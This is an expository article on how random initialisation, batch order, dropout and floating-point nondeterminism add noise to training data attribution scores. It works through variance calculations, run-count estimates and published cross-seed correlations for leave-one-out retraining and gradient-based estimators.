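# Training randomness as a source of noise in influence scores

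## What an influence score measures and where randomness enters training

Training data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. Its basic quantity is the influence score, which measures how much one training example changes a chosen output of the trained model, such as the loss (the error) on a test example. People use these scores to explain predictions, find wrong labels or planted examples, and choose training data. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, which dealt mostly with linear models and small datasets, where the data determine a single best fit. Neural networks have no such unique fit, and their training involves random draws, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and an example's score can differ between them.

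### Retraining without one example

The standard definition compares two models. Train on the whole dataset and note the loss on a test example z′. Then take out one training example z, train again, and note the loss again. The leave-one-out influence of z on z′ is

(loss on z′ after training without z) − (loss on z′ after training with z).

A positive number means that the model did worse without z, so z helped.

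K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate influence with four chairs. Three weigh 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. The fourth, smaller chair weighs 3 kg and is 60 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four has a slope of about 5.1 cm per kg and predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the small chair, the slope is 10 and the prediction is 100 cm, so including the small chair lowers the prediction by about 5 cm.

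Anyone who fits these lines by least squares gets the same 5 cm, on any computer and from any starting guess, because the squared error is convex in the slope and the intercept. It forms a bowl with one lowest point, and every sound fitting procedure ends there. The 5 cm still depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the chair. If the shop had two small chairs, removing one of them would move the line much less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought this kind of analysis to neural networks, assumes a strictly convex loss in its derivation so that the minimum is unique.

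A neural network's loss has many low points, so training from different starting weights can reach quite different parameters with about the same loss (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*). Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe a training run as one sample from a distribution over final weights. The dataset determines this distribution, and removing an example shifts it. A leave-one-out score from two runs compares one draw from the old distribution with one draw from the new, which is why Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the score as a random variable. Holding the original model fixed does not help much, even for someone who cares only about that model, because the comparison model, trained without z, still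 depends on chance.

Papers also differ in how they retrain. K and Søgaard start retraining from the same initial weights as the original run. For a small convolutional network, Koh and Liang remove the example and continue training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues compare groups of runs with and without the example. All of them report leave-one-out influence, but their procedures introduce very different amounts of randomness.

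### Estimators that avoid retraining

Computing exact leave-one-out scores for a dataset of n examples takes n additional training runs. Estimators instead use gradients from one or a few fully trained models. In the formulas below, g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights. A positive score means that z lowers the loss on z′ or, for representer points and TRAK, raises the relevant output.

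The influence function is

g(z′)ᵀ (H + δI)⁻¹ g(z) / n.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang give z slightly more weight in the training loss, calculate how the lowest point moves, and extrapolate to a weight change of −1/n, which is equivalent to removing z. The damping δ is needed because a neural network's loss often doesn't curve upward in every direction, which leaves H without a usable inverse. Koh and Liang set δ to 0.01 for their convolutional network. Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for a tiny network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). K and Søgaard, who inverted the exact Hessian, found that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot.

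TracIn adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints k of one run, with step size ηₖ:

Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · gₖ(z′).

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) first defines an ideal score, which is the sum of the drops in the loss on z′ each time training takes a step on z. A step on z moves the weights by −η g(z), so each drop is roughly η times the dot product of the gradients at z and z′. Replaying a whole run is impractical, so the paper's practical method, TracIn, uses checkpoints. TracIn explains the change in loss between the start and the end of training, but doesn't estimate what would have happened without z.

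The gradient dot product, or Grad-Dot, is the same product at the final weights only:

g(z) · g(z′).

It approximates the effect of one additional training step on z. The cosine version, Grad-Cos, divides by the lengths of the gradients:

g(z) · g(z′) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(z′)‖).

Some outlying examples have very large gradients, and according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), this leads to overestimates of their influence. The division removes this effect.

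Representer points split the model's output on z′ into a sum of contributions, one per training example:

α(z) f(z) · f(z′), with α(z) = −(1/2cn) ∂L(z)/∂Φ(z).

Here f is the output of the last hidden layer, L is the loss, Φ is the model's output before the final activation, and c is the strength of a penalty on the final layer's weights. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the decomposition holds only with such a penalty and at a stationary point of the loss. It also does not account for the rest of the network. Ordinary training rarely stops at a stationary point, so Pruthi and colleagues had to fine-tune the last layer separately to reach one.

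TRAK works with projected gradients:

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p(z)).

The vector φ(z) is the gradient of the model's output on z, multiplied by a random matrix that reduces millions of coordinates to a few thousand or fewer. Φ stacks these vectors for all training examples, and p(z) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. This turns the problem into logistic regression, which is convex and has a well-known leave-one-out formula. *TRAK* then averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. The averaging is meant to reduce differences between seeds, which by definition the training data cannot explain.

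### The random elements of a training run

| Element | What it does | Does a seed fix it? | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Set the point from which training starts | Yes | Pretrained weights take their place, except in new layers |
| Batch order and composition | Decide which examples share an update, and when | Yes, for an unchanged dataset and batch size | Remains |
| Dropout | Switches off a random subset of units at each step | Yes | Remains where the recipe uses it |
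| Data augmentation | Crops, flips or otherwise alters examples at random | Yes, if the seed reaches every data-loading process | Remains where the recipe uses it |
| Order of floating-point additions on parallel hardware | Changes the last digits of sums, because each addition rounds | No | Remains |

Batch order matters because the step an example produces depends on the weights left by earlier batches, so moving the example to a later batch changes the step. K and Søgaard argue that the drop in test loss after a step on an example z depends on both z and the model's state at the time. TracIn's ideal version therefore depends on batch order. The checkpoint version ignores the order in which examples are visited within the run, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an improvement because the order would differ in another run.

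A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. A program can use one seed for everything or separate seeds for separate purposes, and experiments on training noise rely on separate seeds. K and Søgaard vary the initial weights with the data order fixed in one experiment, and vary the order in another. Nguyen and colleagues similarly use ten sets of initial weights in one condition and ten shuffles of the data with the same initial weights in the other.

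A seed fixes only the stream of random numbers, and what a program does with that stream depends on the data. If one example is removed from a dataset of 1,000, the same seed will usually shuffle the remaining 999 into quite different batches. Two runs with the same seed may then diverge from the first step because of the shuffle rather than the missing example's effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the example z in the dataset and setting the weight of its loss to zero.

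A graphics processor splits a large sum among many threads, and in some common operations the order in which it adds the partial results varies from run to run, even when the random seed is fixed. Software libraries offer deterministic versions of many such operations, but these are often slower. Even with deterministic operations, a different processor or library version can change the last digits of the result.

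Fine-tuning continues training from a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Every run starts from the same weights except in new parts, such as a classification layer on top of a language model or the small adapter layers that Nguyen and colleagues train inside a vision transformer. The remaining randomness still matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, repeated fine-tuning on the same instruction data with three seeds. The bias scores varied moderately between seeds, and results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied a little less. The pretrained model also comes from a single random training run, so influence scores that agree across fine-tuning seeds may still be specific to its weights. Few people can afford to pretrain a second model to check.

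### Randomness in the estimator itself

Some estimators make random draws of their own, which change the score even for a single trained model. Koh and Liang fit a logistic regression to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This is a convex problem with one solution, so the choice of training run should make no difference. To avoid inverting the Hessian, they estimated the product they needed from randomly sampled training examples, averaging ten repeats of 5,000 steps each. The resulting scores matched actual retraining well. With a single repeat, the scores were noisier because of the estimator alone, though the most influential examples still stood out. Basu and colleagues tested small networks on the Iris flower dataset and found that scores from sampled curvature agreed slightly less well with retraining than scores from the exact Hessian, with a larger error in deeper networks.

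TRAK's random matrix has a similar effect, because a new matrix gives new scores. But some of the resulting error is systematic. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse a projection from d parameters down to k dimensions. When the test example is also the training example, the true influence is large, and the projection shrinks the score to roughly a fraction k/d of its true value. Averaging over many random matrices would not undo this shrinkage. The exact ranking of examples can change considerably, but strong influences stay well separated from weak ones. The paper's main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, a condition that many neural networks do not meet.

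*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) adds training noise to the output of a retrained model and, as a separate term, method noise to the attribution method's prediction of that output. Method noise here includes random projections and sampled curvature, but also the randomness of the trained model from which the method takes its gradients. This grouping suits the paper's purpose of correcting an evaluation, but for judging a score it combines two sources of noise that have different remedies. More samples or a wider projection will steady the estimate for a finished model, though they require more computation. Only further training runs can show how much of the score depends on the particular training run. Computing the scores twice from the same saved weights separates the two sources. Apart from rounding, any difference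 between the two sets of scores comes from randomness in the estimator, and Grad-Dot without a projection should show none.

### Why the scores have to hold beyond one run

Explaining a particular output is the use of influence scores that comes closest to needing only a single run. Koh and Liang trained a model of hospital readmission on data from which they had removed all but four of the children, three of whom were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the influence scores showed that each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. The model was a logistic regression, so a second fit would have given the same four patients. With a neural network, the analyst would have to check whether they were still the most influential in another run. The natural remedy for the error is to change the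 data and retrain, which works only if those patients also matter in the new run.

A search for mislabelled examples usually relies on self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, which tends to be high when the label is wrong. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the training examples by self-influence. TracIn recovered more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and representer points found less than half. Because a wrong label is wrong in every run, if a new seed brings different examples to the top, whoever inspects the list wastes time on correctly labelled examples and misses mislabelled ones. K and Søgaard say the flagged examples should be likely to harm other models as well as the one at hand. This also applies to poisoned data, which an attacker has planted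 to corrupt the model, since the defender removes the suspected examples and trains again.

Of these uses, data selection is the most vulnerable to training randomness, because the data is always chosen for a model that has not been trained yet. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a definition of influence that accounts for training randomness, and bases its argument on the selection of helpful and harmful examples. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) resampled data for transfer learning according to influence scores and got negative results. K and Søgaard believe that unstable scores explain the failure, because nothing guaranteed that examples with high scores in one model would be useful to a new model trained on a subset of the data.

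## Theory: how variation between runs becomes noise in a score

Write the output of a trained model as f(S, ξ), where S is the training data and ξ stands for all the random draws of the run. The output can be any number of interest, such as the loss on a test example z′. Vary and colleagues split it into two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ).

F(S) is the average output over all possible draws, so it depends only on the data. ε(S, ξ) is one run's deviation from that average. For any fixed S, its mean over the draws is zero and its standard deviation is the training noise σ.

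σ depends heavily on which output is measured. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs (passes through the data), changing only the random draws. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Single predictions varied much more. For example, 36% of the networks classified one image correctly. Errors on different images were nearly independent across runs, so most of the variation cancels in the average over the test set. An influence score for a single test example involves no such average, so the variation does not cancel in this way.

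### Removing one example

Let D be the full dataset and D∖z the same dataset without the example z. The true effect of removing z is δ = F(D∖z) − F(D). Nobody observes F directly, so a leave-one-out experiment with two runs gives

f(D∖z, ξ′) − f(D, ξ) = δ + ε(D∖z, ξ′) − ε(D, ξ).

If the two runs use independent seeds, the variances of the two noise terms add up, and the difference has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². If they share their random draws, the noise terms are correlated and part of the noise cancels. With r as the correlation between the outputs of the paired runs, taken across many seeds, the variance is

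σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r).

We can think of the noise in a run as having two parts, one that the seed would produce with or without z and one that changes when z is removed. For instance, some seeds give models that do badly on z′ whether or not z is in the training set. The common part cancels in the difference, and r is the fraction of the variance that it accounts for. Both formulas assume that σ is the same with and without z. That is usually a fair approximation for one example among thousands, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for and found examples whose removal mainly changes the spread.

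Suppose σ is 0.05 and removing z raises the loss on z′ by δ = 0.001. These numbers are invented, and later calculations reuse them. With independent seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.071, about 70 times the effect. With shared seeds and r = 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.022, still 22 times the effect.

Many experiments save computation by training on the full dataset once and comparing every retrained model with that one run. Averaging over R retrained models (with fresh seeds) then leaves a variance of σ²(1 + 1/R) in each score. This never falls below σ², because the original run's deviation from the average is part of every comparison. That deviation shifts the scores of all training examples equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The noise in the retrained models differs between examples and can still change the ranking.

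### What lowers the correlation between paired runs

With independent seeds, r is zero. With shared seeds, the two runs start identical, and r depends on how far they have drifted apart by the end. That drift depends largely on how the experimenter removes z.

The less disruptive way to remove z is to give it zero weight, as Nguyen and colleagues do. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) likewise describes training as a series of steps on batches chosen in advance, with a weight on each example's loss. If z has zero weight, the two runs are identical until the first batch that contains z. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a still narrower removal, which drops z from the batch at one step and leaves all later batches unchanged.

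Deleting z from the dataset is much more disruptive, because it usually reshuffles the other examples. Even if the program kept the old order and only removed z, every later example in that epoch would move up one place, so each later batch would lose its first example to the batch before it and gain one from the batch after it. Random crops and dropout masks would also go to different examples, because the program assigns them in order.

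After deletion, the shared seed still fixes the initial weights, but this may reduce the noise very little. Jordan used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and varied one at a time. In runs of 64 epochs, any single source produced about as much variation in accuracy as all three together. The standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, and 0.160 when everything varied. In runs of four epochs, however, varying only the initial weights gave 26% less variance than varying all three.

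Zero weight does not guarantee a high r either. Taking z out of one batch changes the weights slightly at that step, and every later step acts on the change. For an example used once, at step s, Wang and colleagues give the approximation

change in loss on z′ ≈ ηₛ g_T(z′)ᵀ [∏ₖ (I − ηₖHₖ)] gₛ(z).

Here gₛ(z) is the gradient on z at step s, g_T(z′) is the gradient on z′ at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step k. The product runs over the steps after s. Each factor shrinks the change in directions where the loss curves gently upward, and enlarges it where the loss curves downward or curves upward so steeply that a step overshoots the minimum. A convex problem with small steps has only the first kind of direction, so the change never grows. In a neural network, the change can grow until the approximation no longer holds.

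Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this growth directly. They copied a network partway through training or at the start, altered one copy slightly, and continued training both with the same batches and random draws. One alteration was the gradient of an extra batch, rescaled to a chosen size, which is similar to the effect of dropping an example. They then checked for a loss barrier, a rise in the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Alterations made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ early in training led to clearly different networks, and conjectures that training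 passes from a chaotic phase into a calmer one.

This early sensitivity is another reason to give an example zero weight rather than delete it. The first 0.5% of a 24-epoch run covers about 12% of the first epoch, so a zero-weighted example has only about a 12% chance of appearing in that stretch. But deleting the example and reshuffling changes every run from the first step.

A tiny change at the start of training may bring r close to zero. Jordan trained pairs of networks with the same seed, but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. A correlation of r between paired runs multiplies their disagreement by 1 − r, so r was about 0.01. In short trainings, the altered pairs disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions and the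 independent pairs on about 8.5%, which implies an r between 0.12 and 0.18. These are rough correlations for predicted classes, not for losses, and a disturbance has the most effect at the start of training. Still, they suggest that the 0.9 in the invented example is probably too high for a network trained from scratch for a long time.

Fine-tuning runs probably vary less than runs trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, though stability varied a lot between tasks. More pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned a BERT language model on two tasks that test whether one text answers or supports another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. For image classifiers trained from scratch, larger batches, a slower initial rise in the step size, and wider and shallower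 networks all improved stability, while the Adam optimiser and weight decay reduced it. None of the settings they tried removed the instability at the start of training. Two networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples, so a low barrier is encouraging but doesn't give a value for r in the formula.

### How many pairs of runs one example needs

Averaging over R independent pairs divides the variance by R, so the standard error of the estimated effect is √(2σ²(1 − r)/R). For an effect δ to equal two standard errors, R has to satisfy δ² = 4 × 2σ²(1 − r)/R, which gives

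R = 8σ²(1 − r)/δ².

With the invented value σ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| What the experimenter removes | Effect δ | Correlation r | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.001 | 0 | 20,000 |
| One example | 0.001 | 0.9 | 2,000 |
| A group of 100 examples with 100 times the effect | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 100 times larger needs 10,000 times fewer pairs. Shared seeds with r = 0.9 reduce the number only by a factor of ten. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives the same scaling: the number of models needed for one example grows at least as fast as one over the square of the error allowed, and scoring a whole dataset multiplies this by the number of examples. In the invented case with independent seeds, the same 20,000 runs on the full dataset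 can be used for every example, but each example also needs 20,000 runs of its own, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would take about a billion runs.

An experiment is also unreliable if the true effect is only two standard errors, because the estimate will fall below that threshold by chance half the time. Detecting the effect about 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many pairs.

The two pairs in the last row of the table are enough only if σ is already known, since two differences are too few to estimate it from. A group of 100 has 100 times the effect of one example only if all its members push the loss in the same direction and their effects add up. If the signs are random, the effects partly cancel, and the typical group effect is about ten times that of one example. The formula then gives 200 pairs. Removing a random group of examples is therefore a much weaker test than removing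 a group chosen for its similar effects.

### Why random subsets behave differently

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) rejects the two-run comparison because its signal-to-noise ratio is too low, and instead uses 400 models, each trained on its own random subset of the data. This helps because each run carries information about thousands of examples at once, even though varying the rest of the data may add noise.

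Suppose that effects add up, so that F(S) = c + Σ aᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and aᵢ is the effect of including it. If each example is included with probability one half, independently of the others, then sᵢ has variance 1/4, and the variance of F(S) across subsets is

Σ aᵢ²/4.

Take 50,000 examples, each with an effect of 0.001 in one direction or the other. The sum of squared effects is 0.05, so the signal variance is 0.0125. The noise variance σ² is 0.0025, as before. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is therefore 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. These figures are as invented as the earlier ones, but they describe the very same examples that each needed 20,000 pairs of runs. (Measured values of λ come with the benchmarks that retrain on subsets.)

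Two random halves of the data differ in the membership of about 25,000 examples. If each example has an effect of about 0.001 and the signs are mixed, most of the effects cancel, but the typical size of their sum still grows with the square root of the number of examples. That gives a typical signal of 0.001 × √25,000, or about 0.16, which is more than twice the noise of 0.071 in the difference between two runs.

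The signs of the effects matter if all subsets have the same size, as they do in the experiments of Vary and colleagues. The signal variance is then close to Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/4, where ā is the average effect. If half of the examples raise the loss by 0.001 and half lower it by 0.001, the average is zero and the signal variance is still 0.0125. If every example lowered the loss by exactly 0.001, all subsets of 25,000 would have the same F(S), and the signal variance would be zero. With independent coin flips, the same dataset would have a signal variance of 0.0125, but all of it would come from differences in subset size.

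Training noise also limits the correlation an attribution method can achieve in a test. Vary and colleagues show that, with R runs averaged per subset, noise multiplies the correlation between predictions and outputs by 1/√(1 + λ/R). With λ = 0.2, a method that predicted F(S) perfectly would reach 0.91 with one run per subset and 0.98 with five. The same reasoning applies to a test on single examples. Effects of ±0.001 have a variance of 0.000001 across examples, and the noise in one pair of independent runs has a variance of 0.005. The ratio λ is then 5,000, and the perfect method would reach a correlation of 0.014.

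So a method can score close to zero in a leave-one-out test even if its predictions are right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this argument under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", in reply to earlier work that took low correlations as evidence against influence functions. It's a good objection to that inference, but it doesn't show that influence functions work, because a method with no merit would also score close to zero.

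Random subsets have a limit of their own, which a low λ can hide. To estimate the effect of one example from subset runs, one compares the average output of the models that had it with the average output of those that did not. For this comparison the other 49,999 examples are a source of noise. The variance of a single output is then 0.0125 + 0.0025 = 0.015, and with M models divided evenly between the two sides the difference has variance 4 × 0.015/M. An effect of 0.001 reaches two standard errors at M = 240,000. That is far cheaper than a billion runs, because the same 240,000 models serve all 50,000 examples, but it is still out of reach. (A regression on all the examples at once could remove some of the noise from the others, but it would need more models than examples.)

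With 400 models, an effect in this setting would have to be at least about 0.025 to reach two standard errors. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* can use 400 models because it measures how a text affects a model's performance on that same text, and an example's effect on itself is often much larger than its effect on others. The ranking was also stable in practice. Agreement between rankings from separate groups of models began to level off near its maximum at 96 models per group.

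A good result on random subsets is evidence about sums of many scores. A method can predict such sums well even if its score for any one example is badly off, because independent errors largely cancel in a sum of 25,000 terms. Determining whether a particular document caused a particular output requires a different kind of evidence.

### The part of the error that better attribution cannot remove

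Let f̂(S) be a prediction, from influence scores, of the output after training on S. Its error in a given run is (f̂(S) − F(S)) − ε(S, ξ). Square this and average over the random draws. The cross term disappears, because ε averages to zero and the prediction was made without knowledge of the new run's draws. What remains is

E[(f̂(S) − f(S, ξ))²] = (f̂(S) − F(S))² + σ².

Ilyas and Engstrom, who split the error this way, call the first term reducible and the second irreducible. A better attribution method can reduce the first term to zero, but the second is the same for every method. In the invented example, predictions made with exact knowledge of F would still typically miss the output of a new run by 0.05. They would account for 83% of the variance in outputs on random subsets (0.0125 out of 0.015), but only about 0.02% of the variance in leave-one-out differences from single pairs of runs.

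In practice f̂ is also random, because it is computed from a trained model's gradients. Averaged over the randomness in that model's training, the reducible term splits again into a squared bias and a variance. An ensemble of E independently trained models divides the variance by E but leaves the bias and σ² unchanged. It therefore brings the prediction closer to F(S), the average over runs, but no ensemble, however large, can predict how the next run will differ from that average.

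The word "irreducible" applies only to someone who doesn't know ξ. Once all the draws are fixed at some ξ₀, the output f(S, ξ₀) depends on the data alone and σ² drops out of the equation. Ilyas and Engstrom use this to separate two questions that the phrase "the influence of z" runs together:

- What does removing z do on average, over all the runs this training procedure might produce? The answer is F(D∖z) − F(D).
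- What would this particular model have done if z had been missing from its training? The answer is f(D∖z, ξ₀) − f(D, ξ₀).

They argue that existing methods address only the average effect across training runs, although people often want to know about the particular model they have. They call this second task single-model attribution and designed their MAGIC method for it. Perfect single-model answers for many seeds could be averaged to get the average effect, but knowing the average effect does not tell anyone what happened in a particular run.

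The single-model question and the average question can easily have answers with opposite signs. With shared draws and r = 0.9, the effect of removing z in a given run has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.022. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, removing z lowers the loss in about 48% of runs, even though it raises the loss on average. Suppose the effect in one run is −0.03. That is the exact answer to the single-model question, and repeating the runs with and without z, using the same draws and deterministic setup, will reproduce it. As an estimate of the average effect, it is almost entirely noise. It is therefore useful for explaining one deployed model but not for choosing data for the next one.

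The single-model question needs to be stated more exactly than it usually is, because "the same run without z" has more than one meaning. Deleting z and giving it zero weight lead to different models under the same seed. Wang and colleagues study a narrower removal that takes away only one appearance of an example, so it differs from both when the example appears in several epochs. The average question is less sensitive to this choice, since a new shuffle is another draw from the same distribution.

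Even a well-defined answer may be hard to predict. Influence functions extrapolate from a tiny change in the weight of z to removing z completely. For this to work, Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, which means roughly that doubling a small change in the weight should about double the change in the output. They note that many standard training routines are not smooth in this sense. Retraining with such a routine still gives a definite number, but a method that adds up one score per example has little chance of predicting it. The sensitivity that lowers r also makes this extrapolation harder, so fixing the seed removes the random variation but may leave an output that changes very abruptly as the weight changes.

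### Where effects do not add up

The calculation for random subsets assumes that influences are additive, and duplicated examples are the simplest case in which they are not. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of an example, and having at least one of them lowers the loss on z′ by an amount a. Removing one copy from the full dataset leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by a. Each copy therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, and the two influences sum to zero instead of a.

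When subsets are random halves of the data, a subset contains at least one of the two copies with probability 3/4, so the pair contributes 3a²/16 to the signal variance. Each copy has its full effect in subsets that lack the other and no effect in the rest, so its average effect is a/2. The best additive prediction gives each copy that value and accounts for a²/8, or two thirds of the pair's contribution. The remaining third depends only on the data, so it belongs to the reducible error in Ilyas and Engstrom's equation, but a method that adds up one score per example can't remove it.

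Near-duplicates behave similarly, and in a single run their order matters as well. Wang and colleagues rewrite their approximation, with a standard simplification of the Hessian, as a recursion. Each training example gets a vector v(z) whose dot product with the final gradient on z′ is the influence of z:

v(z) = ηₛgₛ(z) − ηₛ Σ (g(y) · gₛ(z)) v(y).

The sum runs over every example y in a later batch, with g(y) taken at the step that uses it. The first term is the change z makes to the weights when training uses it. The second subtracts the part of that change that later examples with similar gradients would have made anyway. Their example is a text about quantum computing used early in the training of a language model. The text keeps less of its influence on the final model if many similar texts follow than if few do.

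By this account, two identical texts seen at different points in one training run can have different single-model influence. Influence functions give them identical scores because the formula uses only the final weights. When their influences differ, the identical scores are wrong for that run, but they are still right for the average over random training orders, where neither copy has an advantage.

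Redundancy also limits what more runs can achieve. If a dataset contains 100 near-copies of a document, the effect of removing any one of them may be practically zero, and no number of seeds will reveal it, because R grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Removing all 100 together may produce an effect that two or three pairs of runs can detect. By contrast, when two examples are useful only in combination, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

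## Experiments that compare scores from different training runs

If single-run scores are mostly noise, two runs on the same data should rank the training examples differently. K and Søgaard tested this for leave-one-out retraining and six estimators on two easy image tasks. One task was to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with 1,000 training and 200 test images. The other was to tell A from B in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, with about 800 training and 200 test images. Their small convolutional network, trained with weight decay, classified between 95% and 100% of the images correctly.

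For each comparison, K and Søgaard trained four versions of the network that differed only in the initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in the batch size. For every test image, they compared the scores that the two models in each of the six pairs gave to all the training images. They report the Pearson correlation of the scores, the Spearman correlation of their ranks, and the share of the top tenth in one run that is also in the top tenth in the other. This share would be 10% for two unrelated rankings.

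Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation and then the overlap of the top tenth.

| Method | MNIST: initial weights | MNIST: data order | MNIST: batch size | CoMNIST: initial weights | CoMNIST: data order | CoMNIST: batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.043, 19% | 0.112, 17% | 0.147, 27% | 0.008, 12% | 0.004, 10% | 0.014, 13% |
| Influence functions | 0.023, 26% | 0.071, 33% | 0.011, 30% | 0.000, 27% | 0.005, 32% | 0.010, 29% |
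| TracIn, ideal | 0.574, 55% | 0.354, 19% | – | 0.351, 45% | 0.210, 22% | – |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.782, 56% | 0.849, 79% | 0.739, 75% | 0.791, 63% | 0.826, 70% | 0.819, 68% |
| Representer points | 0.862, 62% | 0.972, 84% | 0.936, 80% | 0.628, 64% | 0.696, 78% | 0.693, 70% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782, 59% | 0.933, 82% | 0.901, 76% | 0.617, 63% | 0.645, 75% | 0.676, 71% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955, 55% | 0.976, 71% | 0.972, 72% | 0.963, 35% | 0.931, 50% | 0.968, 43% |

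Leave-one-out scores from different runs hardly agreed. Retraining involves no approximation, so when only the initial weights or the data order changed, the disagreement must be training noise. Changing the batch size changes the training procedure itself, so it may also change the average effect. If the noise is independent between runs, scores from two runs correlate at 1/(1 + λ), where λ here is the noise-to-signal ratio across training examples. A correlation of 0.043 therefore means a λ of about 22. The classifiers were almost perfect, so removing one image in 1,000 probably changed very little, and a harder task might give a lower ratio.

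That figure of 22 is very rough. K and Søgaard also compared 50 pairs of MNIST models that differed in both initial weights and data order. The Pearson correlation for leave-one-out scores was 0.238, higher than when either factor changed alone. Extra randomness shouldn't improve agreement, so the difference probably comes from which models were in the sample. The Spearman correlation for the same 50 pairs was only 0.050, which suggests that a few extreme scores produced most of the Pearson correlation. Neither table of correlations has error bars.

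Among the estimators, ideal TracIn was much more sensitive to data order than the checkpoint version, as its definition implies.

Grad-Cos has the highest correlations but a mediocre overlap, only 35% on CoMNIST when the initial weights changed. This is likely because there are only two classes. The gradients of two images tend to point the same way if the images share a class and in opposite directions if they don't, so two runs can correlate highly just by agreeing on which class each image belongs to. The top tenth of the dataset is then about the top fifth of one class, and runs that agreed only on the classes would still share about 20% of those examples, which makes 35% unimpressive. For inspecting or deleting the highest-scoring examples, overlap is a more relevant measure than correlation.

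### Averaging over 20 models

Because influence depends on the model's state, K and Søgaard propose averaging each score over the states that training might produce. To approximate this, they trained models with different initial weights and data orders, averaged the scores over 20 of them, and compared the result with the average from 20 other models. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

| Method | MNIST: single models | MNIST: averages of 20 | CoMNIST: single models | CoMNIST: averages of 20 |
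|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.411 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The gradient methods and representer points improved about as much as one could hope. On MNIST, the overlap of the top tenth for checkpoint TracIn rose from 62% to 82%.

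We can check these gains against the formula for two runs, which becomes 1/(1 + λ/R) for two averages over R models. For representer points on CoMNIST, the single-model correlation of 0.500 gives λ = 1 and a prediction of 0.95 for averages of 20, close to the observed 0.943. For leave-one-out on MNIST, the prediction is 0.86, but the observed value was only 0.595, and the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.050 to 0.130. The formula assumes that the noise is about equally large in every model. If a few models produce far larger scores than the rest, averaging 20 models reduces the noise only as much as the formula predicts for a much smaller number. Some of the shortfall may also be due to chance, since there is only one pair of averages to compare.

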